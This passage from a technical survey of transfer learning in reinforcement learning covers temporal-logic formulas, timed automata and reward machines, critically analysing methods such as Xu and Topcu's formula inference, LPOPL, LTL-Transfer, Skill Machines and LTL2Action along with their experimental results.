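The algorithm then looks for a formula that the good runs satisfy and the bad runs violate. The classification rate is the share of runs for which the formula gives the right answer. With so few good runs, many formulas can have the same rate, and Xu and Topcu prefer the ones that rule out the most behaviour. They measure this by information gain. Before the algorithm knows anything, every possible run of length L has some prior probability, and in the experiments all runs are equally likely. Learning that a run satisfies φ eliminates all runs that violate φ and divides the probability of each remaining run by P(φ), the prior probability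 of satisfying φ. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, divided by L. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The ratio is 1/P(φ) for every remaining run, so

I(φ) = −log P(φ) / L.

For runs of 40 steps, a formula that one random run in ten satisfies has an information gain of about 0.06 (with natural logarithms). If one run in a thousand does, the gain is about 0.17. A formula that is always true has a gain of 0, and Xu and Topcu assign 0 to contradictions as well.

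The algorithm maximises the classification rate plus λ times the information gain, with λ = 0.01. With such a small weight, information gain does little more than break ties between formulas that classify equally well. In the target task, classifying one more of the 219 runs correctly adds about 0.0046 to the total. A formula would have to be about 85 million times less likely to hold on a random run to add as much through information gain.

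The algorithm searches by building a decision tree. At the top, it tries each kind of building block and adjusts the block's region and time window to get the highest total. It does this by particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far. The chosen block splits the runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on each group. It stops splitting a group when at least 95% of its runs have the same label, when the tree is two levels deep, or when no free stretch of time remains. Each path to a mostly good group becomes a sequence of blocks, and the algorithm joins these sequences with "or".

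Xu and Topcu accept a formula if it classifies at least 95% of the runs correctly and contains at most four building blocks. Because bad runs far outnumber good ones, a formula can meet the 95% threshold while misclassifying many of the good runs. In the target task, a formula that rejected all 200 bad runs and 10 of the 19 good ones would still classify 95.4% of the runs correctly.

### Refitting it to the target task

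From the source runs, the algorithm inferred

F[1,15] G[0,4] green ∧ F[21,39] yellow,

where "green" is the rectangle with x from 3 to 4 and y from 3 to 5, and "yellow" has x from 7 to 8 and y from 5 to 8. Both rectangles match the true regions exactly.

For the target task, the algorithm keeps the temporal operators and searches for new rectangles and time bounds that fit the target runs. It found

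F[5,18] G[0,5] green ∧ F[24,39] yellow,

with green now at x from 5 to 6 and y from 6 to 7, and yellow at x from 4 to 7 and y from 1 to 2. The green rectangle is again exact, and the yellow one is close to the true region. The algorithm also recovered the longer stay of 5 steps.

If no formula of this shape reaches 95%, the algorithm tries two copies joined by "or", each with its own regions and times. It keeps adding copies until a combination reaches 95%. If the formula becomes too large first, the algorithm transfers nothing.

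Xu and Topcu call two formulas structurally equivalent if they have the same number of sequences, the same number of blocks in each sequence, and the same temporal operators in the same positions. The target formula is structurally transferable from the source formula if the two are structurally equivalent, or if the target formula consists of several copies of the source formula's structure joined by "or". The target task is logically transferable from the source task if a formula that fits the target runs is structurally transferable from one that fits the source runs. Whether a task counts as transferable therefore depends on the runs collected, the 95% threshold and the size limit.

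This test compares only the structure of the formulas. "Reach the pharmacy, then the ward" and "reach the ward, then the sterile room" would pass, since both have the form F[a,b] r ∧ F[c,d] r′. Xu and Topcu list the yes-or-no notion of similarity as a limitation and suggest developing a measure of how similar two formulas are.

The inferred time windows also differ from the task. Suppose the robot waits in the green region from step 2 to step 6, passes through the yellow region at step 12 and never returns there. It completes the source task but violates the inferred formula, which requires a visit to yellow between steps 21 and 39. The mismatch comes partly from the rule that blocks may not overlap in time. The windows also reflect when the 46 successful runs happened to reach each region.

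### Timed automata and the transfer of Q-values

The robot needs to track which stage it has reached and how much time has passed. To count steps, an ordinary automaton needs a separate state for each count. A timed automaton adds clocks that advance with every step, and its transitions can test these clocks or reset them to zero. Its states are called locations.

The automaton for the target formula has four locations and two clocks. The first clock starts with the episode. The second starts when the robot reaches the green region and shows whether the robot has stayed there for 5 steps. The automaton changes location when the robot reaches the green region and again when the robot has stayed for the 5 steps.

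The extended state consists of the robot's state, the automaton's location and the clock values. Each clock can take 41 values, so 81 cells, 4 locations and two clocks give 544,644 combinations, many of them unreachable. Q-learning on these extended states still uses the reward from the environment, and the automaton serves only as the robot's memory.

To transfer Q-values, the algorithm first trains the robot on the source task's extended states. The two formulas have the same structure, so each region, location and clock in the target automaton has a counterpart in the source automaton. For every extended state in the target task, the algorithm then

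1. determines which building block the robot must satisfy next, and so which region it is heading for;
2. finds the source cell whose position relative to the counterpart region's centre is most similar;
3. takes the counterpart location and the nearest value of each counterpart clock;
4. copies the Q-values of all actions from that source state.

For example, suppose the robot has finished its stay in the green region and is at (3, 2) in the target grid, where the centre of the yellow region is at (5.5, 1.5). In the source grid, the centre of yellow is at (7.5, 6.5), so the cell in the same position relative to yellow is (5, 7). The robot in the target task starts with the values it learned in that cell.

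Other cells have no such match. When the robot leaves the green region at (5, 6) in the target task, it is 4.5 cells above the centre of the yellow region. In the source task, the yellow region is near the top of the grid, so no cell is more than 2.5 cells above its centre. The algorithm copies the values from the nearest available cell, which is at the edge of the grid and in or next to the yellow region. These values are of little use for crossing the grid. The robot continues to learn after the transfer and can correct them, so a poor match mainly slows learning.

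### The first case study

Xu and Topcu compared four learners on the target task, with ten simulation runs each. The first, a baseline, used the five most recent states as its memory. The second used a formula the algorithm had refitted without regard to information gain (λ = 0). The third used the formula above, and the fourth used the same formula and started with the transferred Q-values. The table also shows their second case study, described below.

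| Learner | First case: episodes to the optimal policy | Second case: episodes until reward first exceeds 1,000 | Second case: episodes to the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 834,590 | – | not within 2 million |
| Formula inferred with λ = 0 | not within 2 million | – | not within 2 million |
| Inferred formula | 13,850 | 1,540 | about 6,000 |
| Inferred formula and transferred Q-values | 2,220 | 610 | about 6,000 |

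Transferring the formula made learning about 60 times faster, and transferring the Q-values as well made it about 6 times faster again. The averages for these two learners cannot include the 10,000 practice episodes that the algorithm needed to infer the target formula, because the lower average is only 2,220. With those episodes added, the totals are 23,850 episodes without transferred Q-values and 12,220 with them, so transferring the Q-values makes learning about twice as fast, not six times. Both learners still need far fewer episodes than the baseline.

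Both learners also rely on 10,000 practice episodes in the source task, and the one with transferred Q-values needs a fully trained source policy as well. This extra training does not matter if the robot had to learn the source task anyway. If the source task serves only as preparation, and training on it takes about as long as the 13,850 episodes that the target task took, transfer uses more episodes than it saves.

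Xu and Topcu attribute the second learner's failure to its formula being too uninformative. The formula required a stay of only 4 steps and then a visit to a wide strip with x from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 2. This strip contains many cells besides the yellow region that the better formula identifies, so the automaton probably registers success too early. A robot that has crossed the wrong part of the strip can then be in the same extended state as one that has visited the yellow region, although only the second will receive the reward. The robot therefore lacks the memory it needs to choose correctly. This learner did better than the baseline over the first 50,000 episodes, so its formula would have looked adequate in an early comparison.

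### The second case study

Here the robot must discover a hidden rule. In the source task, a 5 × 5 grid, it earns 100 for every step it spends in one of two green regions, for up to 25 steps. It must return to a blue region at least every 8 steps. If it breaks this rule, the episode ends with a reward of −800. The target task has a 7 × 7 grid, four green regions, two blue ones and a limit of 40 steps. The robot must return to a blue region every 10 steps, and it must be the same one each time.

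Xu and Topcu collected 1,000 episodes in each task and labelled the runs by length instead of reward, because a longer run means the robot obeyed the rule for longer. They counted runs of at least 20 steps as good, which gave 22 good runs in the source task and 34 in the target task, and again drew 200 bad runs at random. A good run could still end by breaking the rule, so they removed the last state of each one to leave only behaviour that obeyed it.

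For the source task, the algorithm inferred G[0,25] F[0,8] blue. A single formula of this shape did not fit the target runs, so it used two copies:

G[0,40] F[0,10] blue₁ ∨ G[0,40] F[0,10] blue₂.

All the inferred regions were exact, and the formula captures the requirement to keep returning to the same blue region. Each half of the formula has its own automaton. At the start of an episode, a simple criterion, such as which region is nearer, determines which automaton the robot will use.

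When Xu and Topcu left out information gain, the algorithm inferred a formula that merged the two blue regions into one rectangle. A robot that alternates between the two regions would satisfy that formula but break the actual rule. Neither the learner using this formula nor the baseline found the optimal policy within 2 million episodes.

Transferred Q-values helped the robot earn a high reward sooner, after 610 episodes instead of 1,540 (again not counting the practice episodes). A reward of 1,000 corresponds to ten steps in the green regions without breaking the rule. The robot took about 6,000 episodes to reach the optimal policy with or without the transfer. The early benefit would matter most where poor performance during training has serious consequences.

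### What the experiments establish

The case studies give good evidence that an automaton inferred from a few successful runs can help an agent learn. They do not show how much the structure borrowed from the source task contributes, because every formula in the comparison used it, including the one inferred with λ = 0. The comparison lacks a learner that infers its formula from the target runs alone, which the decision-tree algorithm could do. Borrowing the structure narrows the search, which could well help when there are only 19 good examples, but the experiments do not test this. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires a matched comparison without the earlier experience as evidence for a related claim, that structure learned before any reward is available helps an agent later.

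Xu and Topcu also chose pairs of tasks designed to have the same structure. An experiment with tasks that look alike but require different behaviour would show how often a harmful transfer passes their test.

The inferred formula describes what distinguished the good runs from the bad ones, which may not be what the designer wants. If an algorithm labelled runs of Alechina and Logan's boat race by their reward, runs in which the boat shuttled over one tile would count as good, and the inferred formula would describe shuttling. Other methods avoid this problem by inferring formulas from human demonstrations, in which a person has already chosen the behaviour.

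Learning a prohibition in this way also requires violations. In the second case study, at least 978 of the 1,000 practice runs in the source task and 966 in the target task must have ended in a violation, because they stopped within 20 steps and nothing else ends an episode that early. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital could not let a robot enter the sterile room hundreds of times so that an algorithm could infer the rule against entering it.

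Even a correct formula does not guarantee compliance here, because the automaton tracks progress without blocking any action, and the robot still maximises the environment's reward. In the second case study, the robot has a reason to obey because the environment deducts 800 for breaking the rule. Without that penalty, it could violate the inferred formula without losing reward.

Xu and Topcu also note that the first episodes may not reveal everything about a task, especially a complicated one, so the inferred formula can be incomplete or biased. They propose splitting complicated tasks into simpler ones, or alternating between inference and learning so that later experience can correct the formula.

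### Correcting the inference during training

The second proposal soon became a method. The algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) starts with a guess at the reward machine and trains the agent on it. Whenever an episode's rewards differ from those the guess predicts, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample. It then infers a new machine, as small as possible, that agrees with all the counterexamples so far. If a state of the new machine would give the same rewards as a state of the old one for every future sequence of labels, the algorithm copies the old state's Q-values to the new state. A theorem justifies the copying by showing that such states have identical optimal Q-values when both machines correctly describe the task's rewards.

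In a driving task, this method found the optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. Two baselines, one of which remembered the labels it had encountered, still earned almost nothing after 2 million. Xu and colleagues also prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, provided that episodes are long enough. The required length is at least

2^(n+1) (m + 1) − 1

steps, where n is the number of states in the environment and m the number in the true reward machine. For their office example, a grid of 108 cells, this is more than 10³² steps, and the experiment used episodes of 1,000. Finding the smallest machine is also computationally hard, so the experiments used a faster heuristic to which the proof does not apply. The theorem is best read as a sign that the approach is sound in principle. A small machine may not even be the best choice in every setting: *Inferring Reward Machines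 and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites earlier work showing that minimal reward machines are not necessarily optimal when the agent cannot observe the full state.

Xu and colleagues only suggest using their method for transfer between tasks, and one of their results shows a difficulty. In the driving task, the inferred machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every sequence of labels that could occur there. The two may disagree on sequences that occur in another environment. For example, if the door to the sterile room was locked throughout the first task, the robot never entered, so no counterexample could correct what the machine does when someone opens that door in the next building.

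*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to hidden changes in how the environment behaves. In a simulated therapy, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent visits certain gene sites in the right order, after which they tend to improve. The algorithm recovered the correct automaton and performed as well as an agent given that automaton from the start. The algorithm needs prior knowledge of events that can happen only before or only after the change, such as a worsening of symptoms. Like the method of Xu and colleagues, it works within one task.

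### Transfer through a shared automaton

Other researchers address transfer between environments but assume that the automaton is known. In *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023), a teacher agent and a student agent have the same objective in different environments. For each automaton transition, the algorithm averages the teacher's Q-values over all the experiences in which that transition occurred. During training, the student's Q-values move towards a mixture,

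β × (teacher's average) + (1 − β) × (student's own estimate),

where β is 0.999 raised to the number of times the student has sampled the transition. The teacher's share is about 37% after 1,000 samples and below 1% after 5,000. With finitely many states and actions, and under the usual conditions on learning rates, the student still converges to its own optimal values.

This removes the need to match cells by their relative position, so the two environments can have different states and actions. In the experiments, knowledge from a 7 × 7 grid sped up learning in a 10 × 10 grid and in a continuous space. However, the averages are coarse, because the hint for a transition is the same wherever in the environment the transition occurs.

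Singireddy and colleagues also explain why the automaton alone can be misleading. In one of their environments, the agent can complete its task with one diamond or ten pieces of gold. A method that estimates values from the automaton alone gives the diamond route a higher value because it has fewer transitions, but that route requires 30 pieces of iron, which take a long time to collect. The teacher's averages reflect how long each route took, but they help only if the good routes are similar in both environments. Transfer can make learning slower than starting from scratch if the automaton misrepresents the environment.

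This example also casts doubt on the theoretical claim in *RLAF* (2025) that transfer through a shared automaton reduces the experience needed in a larger environment by a factor that grows with the ratio of the two environments' dimensions. The argument relies on automaton transitions being independent of how each environment represents its states. But the value of a transition depends on how many steps it takes, which can differ between environments that share an automaton.

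Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, infer a reward machine and transfer it. They argue that ordinary reward machines are hard to reuse because their labels refer to individual objects. An ordinary machine for "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal" must track which checkpoints the agent has visited, and the number of possible sets grows from 4 with two checkpoints to 64 with six. The machines in *FORM* use first-order logic, which can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" in a single condition, so the same machine works for any number of checkpoints.

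Ardon and colleagues inferred a machine in a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it with four and six. Each state of the machine has its own policy. The agent kept its policy for going to the goal and retrained the one for visiting the checkpoints, starting from the old version. It learned considerably faster than an agent that started from scratch, a comparison that Xu and Topcu's study lacks for the formula's structure. But the agent with transfer received both the machine and the policies, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The machine contains no time bounds, so they had no deadlines to refit for the larger tasks.

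## Reusing learned skills under new formulas

Xu and Topcu's robot first had to discover its task. If the designer supplies the formulas instead, the agent can apply behaviour it learned under old formulas directly to new ones in the same environment.

### One policy for each remaining formula

*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), which trains one agent on many tasks at once. The tasks are co-safe formulas, meaning that a finite trace is enough to show that a run satisfies them. F w ("eventually w") is co-safe but G¬s ("never s") is not, so the designer states prohibitions with "until", as in ¬s U w ("no s until w").

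The algorithm progresses each task under every possible set of true propositions, adds the resulting formulas to its list, and repeats until no new formulas appear. Suppose the tasks are "pharmacy, then ward", F(p ∧ F w), and "laundry, then ward", F(l ∧ F w). Both progress to F w, so the list grows to three formulas. The algorithm learns separate Q-values for each formula.

In each episode the agent attempts one task and chooses actions using the Q-values of whatever formula remains. Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. LPOPL therefore uses every step to update the Q-values of every formula on the list. For a formula ψ, a step from state x to x′ with action a gives

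Q_ψ(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q_ψ(x, a) + α (r + γ max Q_ψ′(x′, a′)),

where ψ′ is what remains of ψ after the step. The reward r is 1 if ψ′ is true and 0 otherwise, and the future term drops out once ψ′ is true or false. A robot that wanders into the ward while looking for the laundry thus also learns something about F w.

In this update, "pharmacy, then ward" takes its future value from the Q-values for "ward". If there are two pharmacies, the robot learns to use the one that makes the whole trip shortest, whereas a robot that learned "reach the pharmacy" as a separate skill would go to the nearer one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task when the Q-values are stored in a table, but their experiments used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. The list of formulas can also grow exponentially with the length of a task, although they did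 not see this in practice.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on ten crafting tasks in grids modelled on the game Minecraft. The closest competitor learned one skill per proposition and used the formula to exclude irrelevant skills. It needed only 8 policies, compared with 27 for LPOPL, and improved about as fast at first, but it settled on longer routes. The gap was clearest on five maps that the researchers had picked out of 1,000 because separate skills do especially badly there. Because of that selection, the results on those maps indicate how large the loss can be but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

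Another test removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks (grass and wood for a bed can be collected in either order), which raised the best achievable reward by 8%. A further rule required the agent to be in a shelter at night. LPOPL still performed best, though the tasks became considerably harder.

LPOPL transfers to few new formulas because it has policies only for formulas on its list. After training on F(p ∧ F w), the agent can carry out F w but has no policy for F(w ∧ F p).

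### Cutting policies into skills

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) splits LPOPL's policies into skills it can reuse for other formulas. It builds on the options framework, in which a skill (an "option") consists of a policy, the states where it may start and a condition for stopping.

Each LPOPL policy belongs to one state of a task's automaton. While the robot follows the policy, the automaton stays in that state as long as the labels meet one condition, and it moves on when they meet a second. LTL-Transfer describes a skill by these two conditions. For ¬s U w, the first condition is that the robot is in neither the ward nor the sterile room, and the second is that it is in the ward. This is a reach-avoid subgoal, which requires making one set of propositions true while keeping another set false. The description does not depend on the original task, so the skill can be reused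 for any formula whose automaton needs such a step.

One policy may trigger different transitions from different starting points. If the task is to visit the pharmacy and the ward in either order, the robot will often go to the nearer one first. The algorithm turns this policy into two skills and estimates how likely each transition is from each state. In a grid, it runs the policy repeatedly from every cell and counts the outcomes. If 18 of 20 runs from a cell end at the pharmacy, the pharmacy skill has an estimated success probability of 0.9 from that cell. The algorithm has to do these runs only once per environment.

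When a new formula arrives, the algorithm

1. builds the formula's automaton;
2. looks for skills that match each transition, and deletes the transition if it finds none;
3. finds the remaining paths from the current automaton state to the accepting state;
4. collects the skills that match the first transition on any of these paths, and runs the one with the highest estimated success from the agent's position;
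5. returns to step 3 if the automaton has moved on, and otherwise drops the skill and tries the next best.

It reports failure if it runs out of skills before reaching the accepting state.

### Wood, but not before the axe

Liu and colleagues illustrate the matching with an agent that has learned F axe and F wood. Its new task is to collect wood, but not before the axe:

F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe).

Simply chaining "get axe" and "get wood" breaks the rule on the paper's example map because the agent crosses cells with wood on its way to the axe. It learned that route under F axe, which does not forbid wood.

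The new automaton stays in its starting state until the agent reaches an axe or wood. It moves on if the agent reaches an axe first, and it moves to permanent failure if the agent reaches wood first. The "get axe" skill maintains only the condition "not at an axe" along the way, so the agent could enter a cell with wood, and the algorithm rejects the skill. It also rejects "get wood", because that skill would cause the failure. No skill can now take the automaton out of its starting state, so the algorithm deletes the transitions, finds no path to the accepting state and reports failure before the agent has moved.

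For the weaker task F(axe ∧ F wood), the agent may touch wood early as long as it touches wood again after getting the axe, so the algorithm can chain the two skills.

The matching test has two versions. The Constrained version requires that every label the skill maintains also keeps the new automaton in its current state, and that every label the skill triggers also causes the intended transition. The Relaxed version requires only that some labels do so in each case, but none of the skill's labels may lead to permanent failure, and the skill's trigger must always move the automaton out of its current state.

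In the weaker task, "get axe" passes the Relaxed test but fails a strict reading of the Constrained one. Its trigger, "at an axe", also covers a cell containing both an axe and wood, which would complete the whole task at once instead of causing the intended transition. The test compares only the logical conditions, so this case counts even though no cell on the maps holds two objects.

The same feature makes the method overcautious. Even if the learned route to the axe avoided all wood, the algorithm would reject the skill for the strict task. A policy trained on ¬wood U axe would pass the Relaxed test, so the range of new tasks the agent can solve depends heavily on which prohibitions were included in its training.

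### The experiments

Liu and colleagues used four 19 × 19 maps with nine types of object. They trained the agent on 50 formulas and tested it on 100 unseen formulas of each of five kinds.

| Kind | Typical constraint | Reading | Can a run break it for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | ¬b U a | no b before a | yes |
| Soft | F(a ∧ F b) | b at or after a; earlier visits to b allowed | no |
| Strictly soft | F(a ∧ X F b) | b strictly after a; earlier visits to b allowed | no |
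| No orders | F a ∧ F b | any order | no |
| Mixed | a mixture of the ordering constraints above | | yes, if it includes a hard one |

They report that the agent completed over 90% of the 500 unseen tasks and never violated a safety constraint. But 300 of these tasks have no constraint that a run can permanently violate, so only the other 200, the hard and mixed tasks, test safety. The 300 are also easy, and the agent completed nearly all of them. An agent that completed all 300 could fail a quarter of the hard and mixed tasks and still reach 90% overall. The version that Liu, Shah and colleagues (2024) later published reports the two groups separately, with success on over 90% of 100 challenging tasks and on all 300 easier ones. Tasks with only hard constraints remained the most difficult.

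The comparison method was LTL2Action, the neural policy of Vaezipoor and colleagues that takes the formula as an input. It violated constraints about as often as an agent acting at random, but Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 50 formulas, and such a policy is normally trained on far more. LTL-Transfer can also refuse a task, while LTL2Action always acts, and an agent that refused every task would have a violation rate of zero. The results are therefore good evidence that LTL-Transfer needs few training tasks, but weaker evidence about how its safety compares with that of a fully trained neural policy.

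With the Constrained test, most failures occurred because the algorithm found no path to the accepting state. With the Relaxed test, the agent more often started and then ran out of safe skills. In one example, an agent trained on only five formulas had to visit a workbench, grass and an axe in any order. It did not start under the Constrained test but completed the task under the Relaxed test, crossing some wood on the way, which the formula allowed.

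Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the 2022 demonstration, the robot learned two tasks in simulation, taking a book to one desk and juice to another. It then completed eight new fetch-and-deliver tasks without further training. As expected, it did not attempt two others. One of these required it to deliver the book before touching the juice, and its skill for fetching the book did not guarantee that it would avoid the juice. In the later version, Liu and colleagues trained on 20 tasks, and the robot completed all 50 new tasks they ran. The robot learned only to navigate between the cells of a small grid, and existing software handled the grasping and detailed movements.

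### What "sound" means here

Liu and colleagues describe the 2022 algorithm as sound and terminating. "Sound" means that if the algorithm reports success, the run has satisfied the formula. This follows almost directly from the design, because the algorithm reports success only after the automaton has read the actual trace and reached its accepting state. An agent that acted at random and checked its trace afterwards would also be sound. A sound algorithm can still fail to complete tasks that are possible. On the example map, the agent could collect the axe and then the wood without breaking the rule, but the algorithm does not attempt the task.

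Safety is a separate claim that depends on the matching test. The test covers only the labels a skill should maintain or trigger, but a skill can also end in other ways. Suppose the agent learned ¬wood U axe and, from a certain cell, 90% of its runs reach the axe while 10% end on wood. Ending on wood violates the new formula, but the test doesn't cover "wood" because that label is in neither of the skill's conditions. The published algorithm chooses the skill with the highest estimated success and sets no minimum, so it could run this one.

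In a deterministic grid with a fixed policy, one run from each cell is enough to determine what a skill does. In a stochastic environment, trial runs give only an estimate. A skill that succeeds in all of 100 trial runs could still plausibly have a failure rate of 3%, and a task that chains five such skills would then fail about 14% of the time. For the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues raised the probability that the agent slips from 0 to 0.4 and found that the success rate fell by only 3%. They report success rates for this test but not separate violation rates. If a slip can move the agent into a neighbouring cell, a path beside a forbidden object is never completely safe, whichever skill the agent uses.

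The method also assumes the labelling function is correct. If the function fails to mark a cell that contains wood, the automaton doesn't register the violation, and the algorithm can report success on a run that broke the rule. The success estimates are specific to the map, so they may be wrong if someone moves the objects.

### The cost in route length

LTL-Transfer does not keep LPOPL's guarantee of optimality in the tabular case. It picks the skill most likely to cause the next transition, regardless of how long the skill takes or where it leaves the agent. Each skill is also shaped by the task it was learned on. A policy trained on "wood, then factory" takes the agent to the wood that makes that trip shortest. If LTL-Transfer reuses the policy for "wood, then toolshed", the agent still goes to that wood, even if there is some next to the toolshed. Liu and colleagues leave optimal solutions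 to future work.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes this focus on one subgoal at a time as myopic. That limitation can be worth accepting. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), whose method also works through an automaton one subgoal at a time, reports substantially better generalisation to complex unseen formulas than competing methods.

### Skills that record broken constraints

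*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2024) addresses the skills that LTL-Transfer has to reject. An agent that can fetch blue objects and fetch boxes can chain these skills to fetch a blue object and then a box, but not to fetch a blue object that is not a box. Training a skill for every such condition is impractical, because even three propositions give 256 conditions to reach and 256 to maintain.

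Their agent learns one basic skill for each proposition and one for each constraint, which makes six for three propositions. While learning to reach the axe, it records whether it has touched wood on the way, and it learns separate values for arriving with and without having touched wood. The agent can therefore aim to arrive without touching wood when a new formula forbids it, including in the task that LTL-Transfer did not attempt.

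To combine skills, the agent takes the maximum of their values for "or" and the minimum for "and". For "not", it subtracts the skill's value from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. A planning step then chooses a combination for each state of the new automaton. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent can complete the task within its constraints if the states it needs are reachable. They also assume a deterministic environment, so that the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The route may not be the shortest, but the agent can improve it with further learning.

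In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues object that this approach assumes the task is possible, whereas LTL-Transfer stops when its skills are not enough. An agent with richer skills would need to refuse fewer tasks, but it would still need a way to recognise impossible ones.

### Learning over a lifetime

These methods train on a fixed set of tasks and then stop learning. LSRM, the method in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines*, keeps adding to what the agent knows as new tasks arrive. It extends LTL with a "then" operator, ∼, which makes tasks easier to split into subtasks. Progression of F(a ∧ X F b) yields F b but never F a. The equivalent formula (F a) ∼ (F b) splits into F a and F b, which the agent can reuse for (F b) ∼ (F a).

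The agent's memory is a reward machine whose states are formulas, each with its own Q-values. After the agent learns the task "coffee, then office", the memory contains the formula for that task, F coffee and F office. Learning "mail, then office" next adds only the formula for the new task and F mail. To begin a new task, the agent combines the Q-values of the task's parts and then continues learning. Averaging the Q-values worked best for "and". For "or", the best choice was the higher of the parts' Q-values, and for "then", the Q-values of the part that comes first.

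On a sequence of six office tasks and another of ten crafting tasks, LSRM learned faster than methods without transfer in every phase except the first, when it had nothing to transfer. Even the worst ways of combining Q-values beat the basic method without transfer. All the environments were grids with discrete actions. Nothing prevents the agent from breaking a constraint while it learns.

LSRM also rewrites each task to minimise the number of parts it has not yet learned. One of its rules replaces (φ₁ ∼ φ₃) ∧ (φ₂ ∼ φ₃) with (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∼ φ₃. The paper states this rule for all formulas. It works when φ₃ is a plain "eventually" task, but it can weaken a prohibition. For example, suppose φ₁ is "get coffee", φ₂ is "get mail" and φ₃ is "touch no furniture until reaching the office". An agent that gets coffee, bumps into furniture, gets the mail and goes straight to the office violates the original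 formula but satisfies the rewritten one. A designer who uses this rule for tasks with constraints should check that the two versions are equivalent.

### Skills that predict their outcomes

LTL-Transfer estimates in advance what each skill will do from each state, which is practical in a small grid. The skills in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) instead generate actions together with a prediction of which propositions will become true. A standard planner picks a sequence of skills, the robot carries out the first, and the planner then replans from the updated predictions. The goals are conditions to reach, written in the planning language PDDL, so they do not include LTL's rules about what must happen along the way. A wrong prediction could also lead the planner to treat an unfinished step as complete.

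## Training one policy to follow any formula

LTL-Transfer keeps a library of skills and does not attempt a task when no skill fits. The alternative is to train a single neural network for zero-shot transfer, giving it the formula as an input alongside the robot's observations. For each training episode, the algorithm draws a random task from a large set and rewards the agent for completing it.

A neural network takes vectors as input, so each method must turn the formula into a vector. Some methods encode the formula's syntax, while others encode its automaton, a path of subgoals through the automaton, or a label describing the automaton's current state. All of them use a fixed list of propositions, so a new formula can combine these in new ways but cannot include a proposition that was absent from training.

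### Short-sightedness

A policy is easiest to train when its only input is the next subgoal, but such a policy is short-sighted, as LTL-Transfer is. Suppose the hospital has two pharmacies and the task is "pharmacy, then ward", F(p ∧ F w).

| | Steps to the pharmacy | Steps from there to a ward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy A | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Pharmacy B | 10 | 5 | 15 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching a pharmacy is worth 0.95 at A and 0.90 at B, so a policy that has learned only "reach a pharmacy" goes to A. But the whole task is worth 0.64 through A and 0.86 through B.

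Here the robot only loses time, but in other environments a short-sighted policy can fail the task. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a grid with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, one also has a red square, and the other has a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. Because the first subgoal is the same in both cases, a short-sighted policy has no information about which room to pick and succeeds half the time, while a policy that receives the whole formula can always succeed.

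### The formula's syntax

*Encoding Formulas as Deep Networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) introduced an early method. As Jackermeier and Abate describe it, the method uses a small recurrent network for each element of the formula and connects these networks to match the formula's structure. For G¬s, it would connect networks for "always", "not" and "sterile room". The method could handle some formulas outside its training distribution. However, the formula stays the same throughout the episode, so the networks have to keep track of what the agent has already done, which makes learning harder.

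LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al.) removes this burden by progressing the formula, so its network receives only what remains of it. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to true and −1 when it progresses to false, and the episode ends in either case.

To encode the formula, LTL2Action treats its syntax tree as a graph. The tree for ¬s U w has four nodes: U, ¬, s and w. An edge runs from each part to the operator that contains it, and different edge types mark the left and right sides of "until", because ¬s U w and w U ¬s mean different things. Each node starts with a vector that identifies its symbol. A graph neural network then updates all the vectors in rounds:

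new x_v = f( Σ_r Σ_u W_r x_u / n_r ).

Here v is the node, r runs over the edge types, u runs over the n_r nodes connected to v by edges of type r, W_r is a learned matrix for that type, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Each node also has an edge to itself, so it keeps its own information. In the example, information about s reaches ¬ in the first round and U in the second. After a set number of rounds, the vector at the top of the tree represents the formula.

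The network must learn what the operators mean while it learns to move around. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore pretrain the graph network in a game without an environment. The agent receives a formula, and each action makes one proposition true. The agent must progress the formula to true in as few moves as possible. For the delivery task in its "until" form, ¬s U (p ∧ (¬s U w)), the best moves are p and then w, while s loses the game. Training in the real environment then starts from the pretrained graph network, which made learning faster. The pretrained network can be reused in several environments as long as the distribution of formulas stays the same.

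The main tests used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. In one set of tasks, the agent had to complete several sequences of letters in parallel. The other set, with more than 970 million tasks, added letters to avoid. The table shows the average total reward on the avoidance tasks, where 1 means the agent completed every task. The first column gives results for new tasks sampled from the training distribution, and the other two for tasks larger than any in training.

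| Encoding | Same distribution | Longer sequences | More parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network, with progression | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Short-sighted | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

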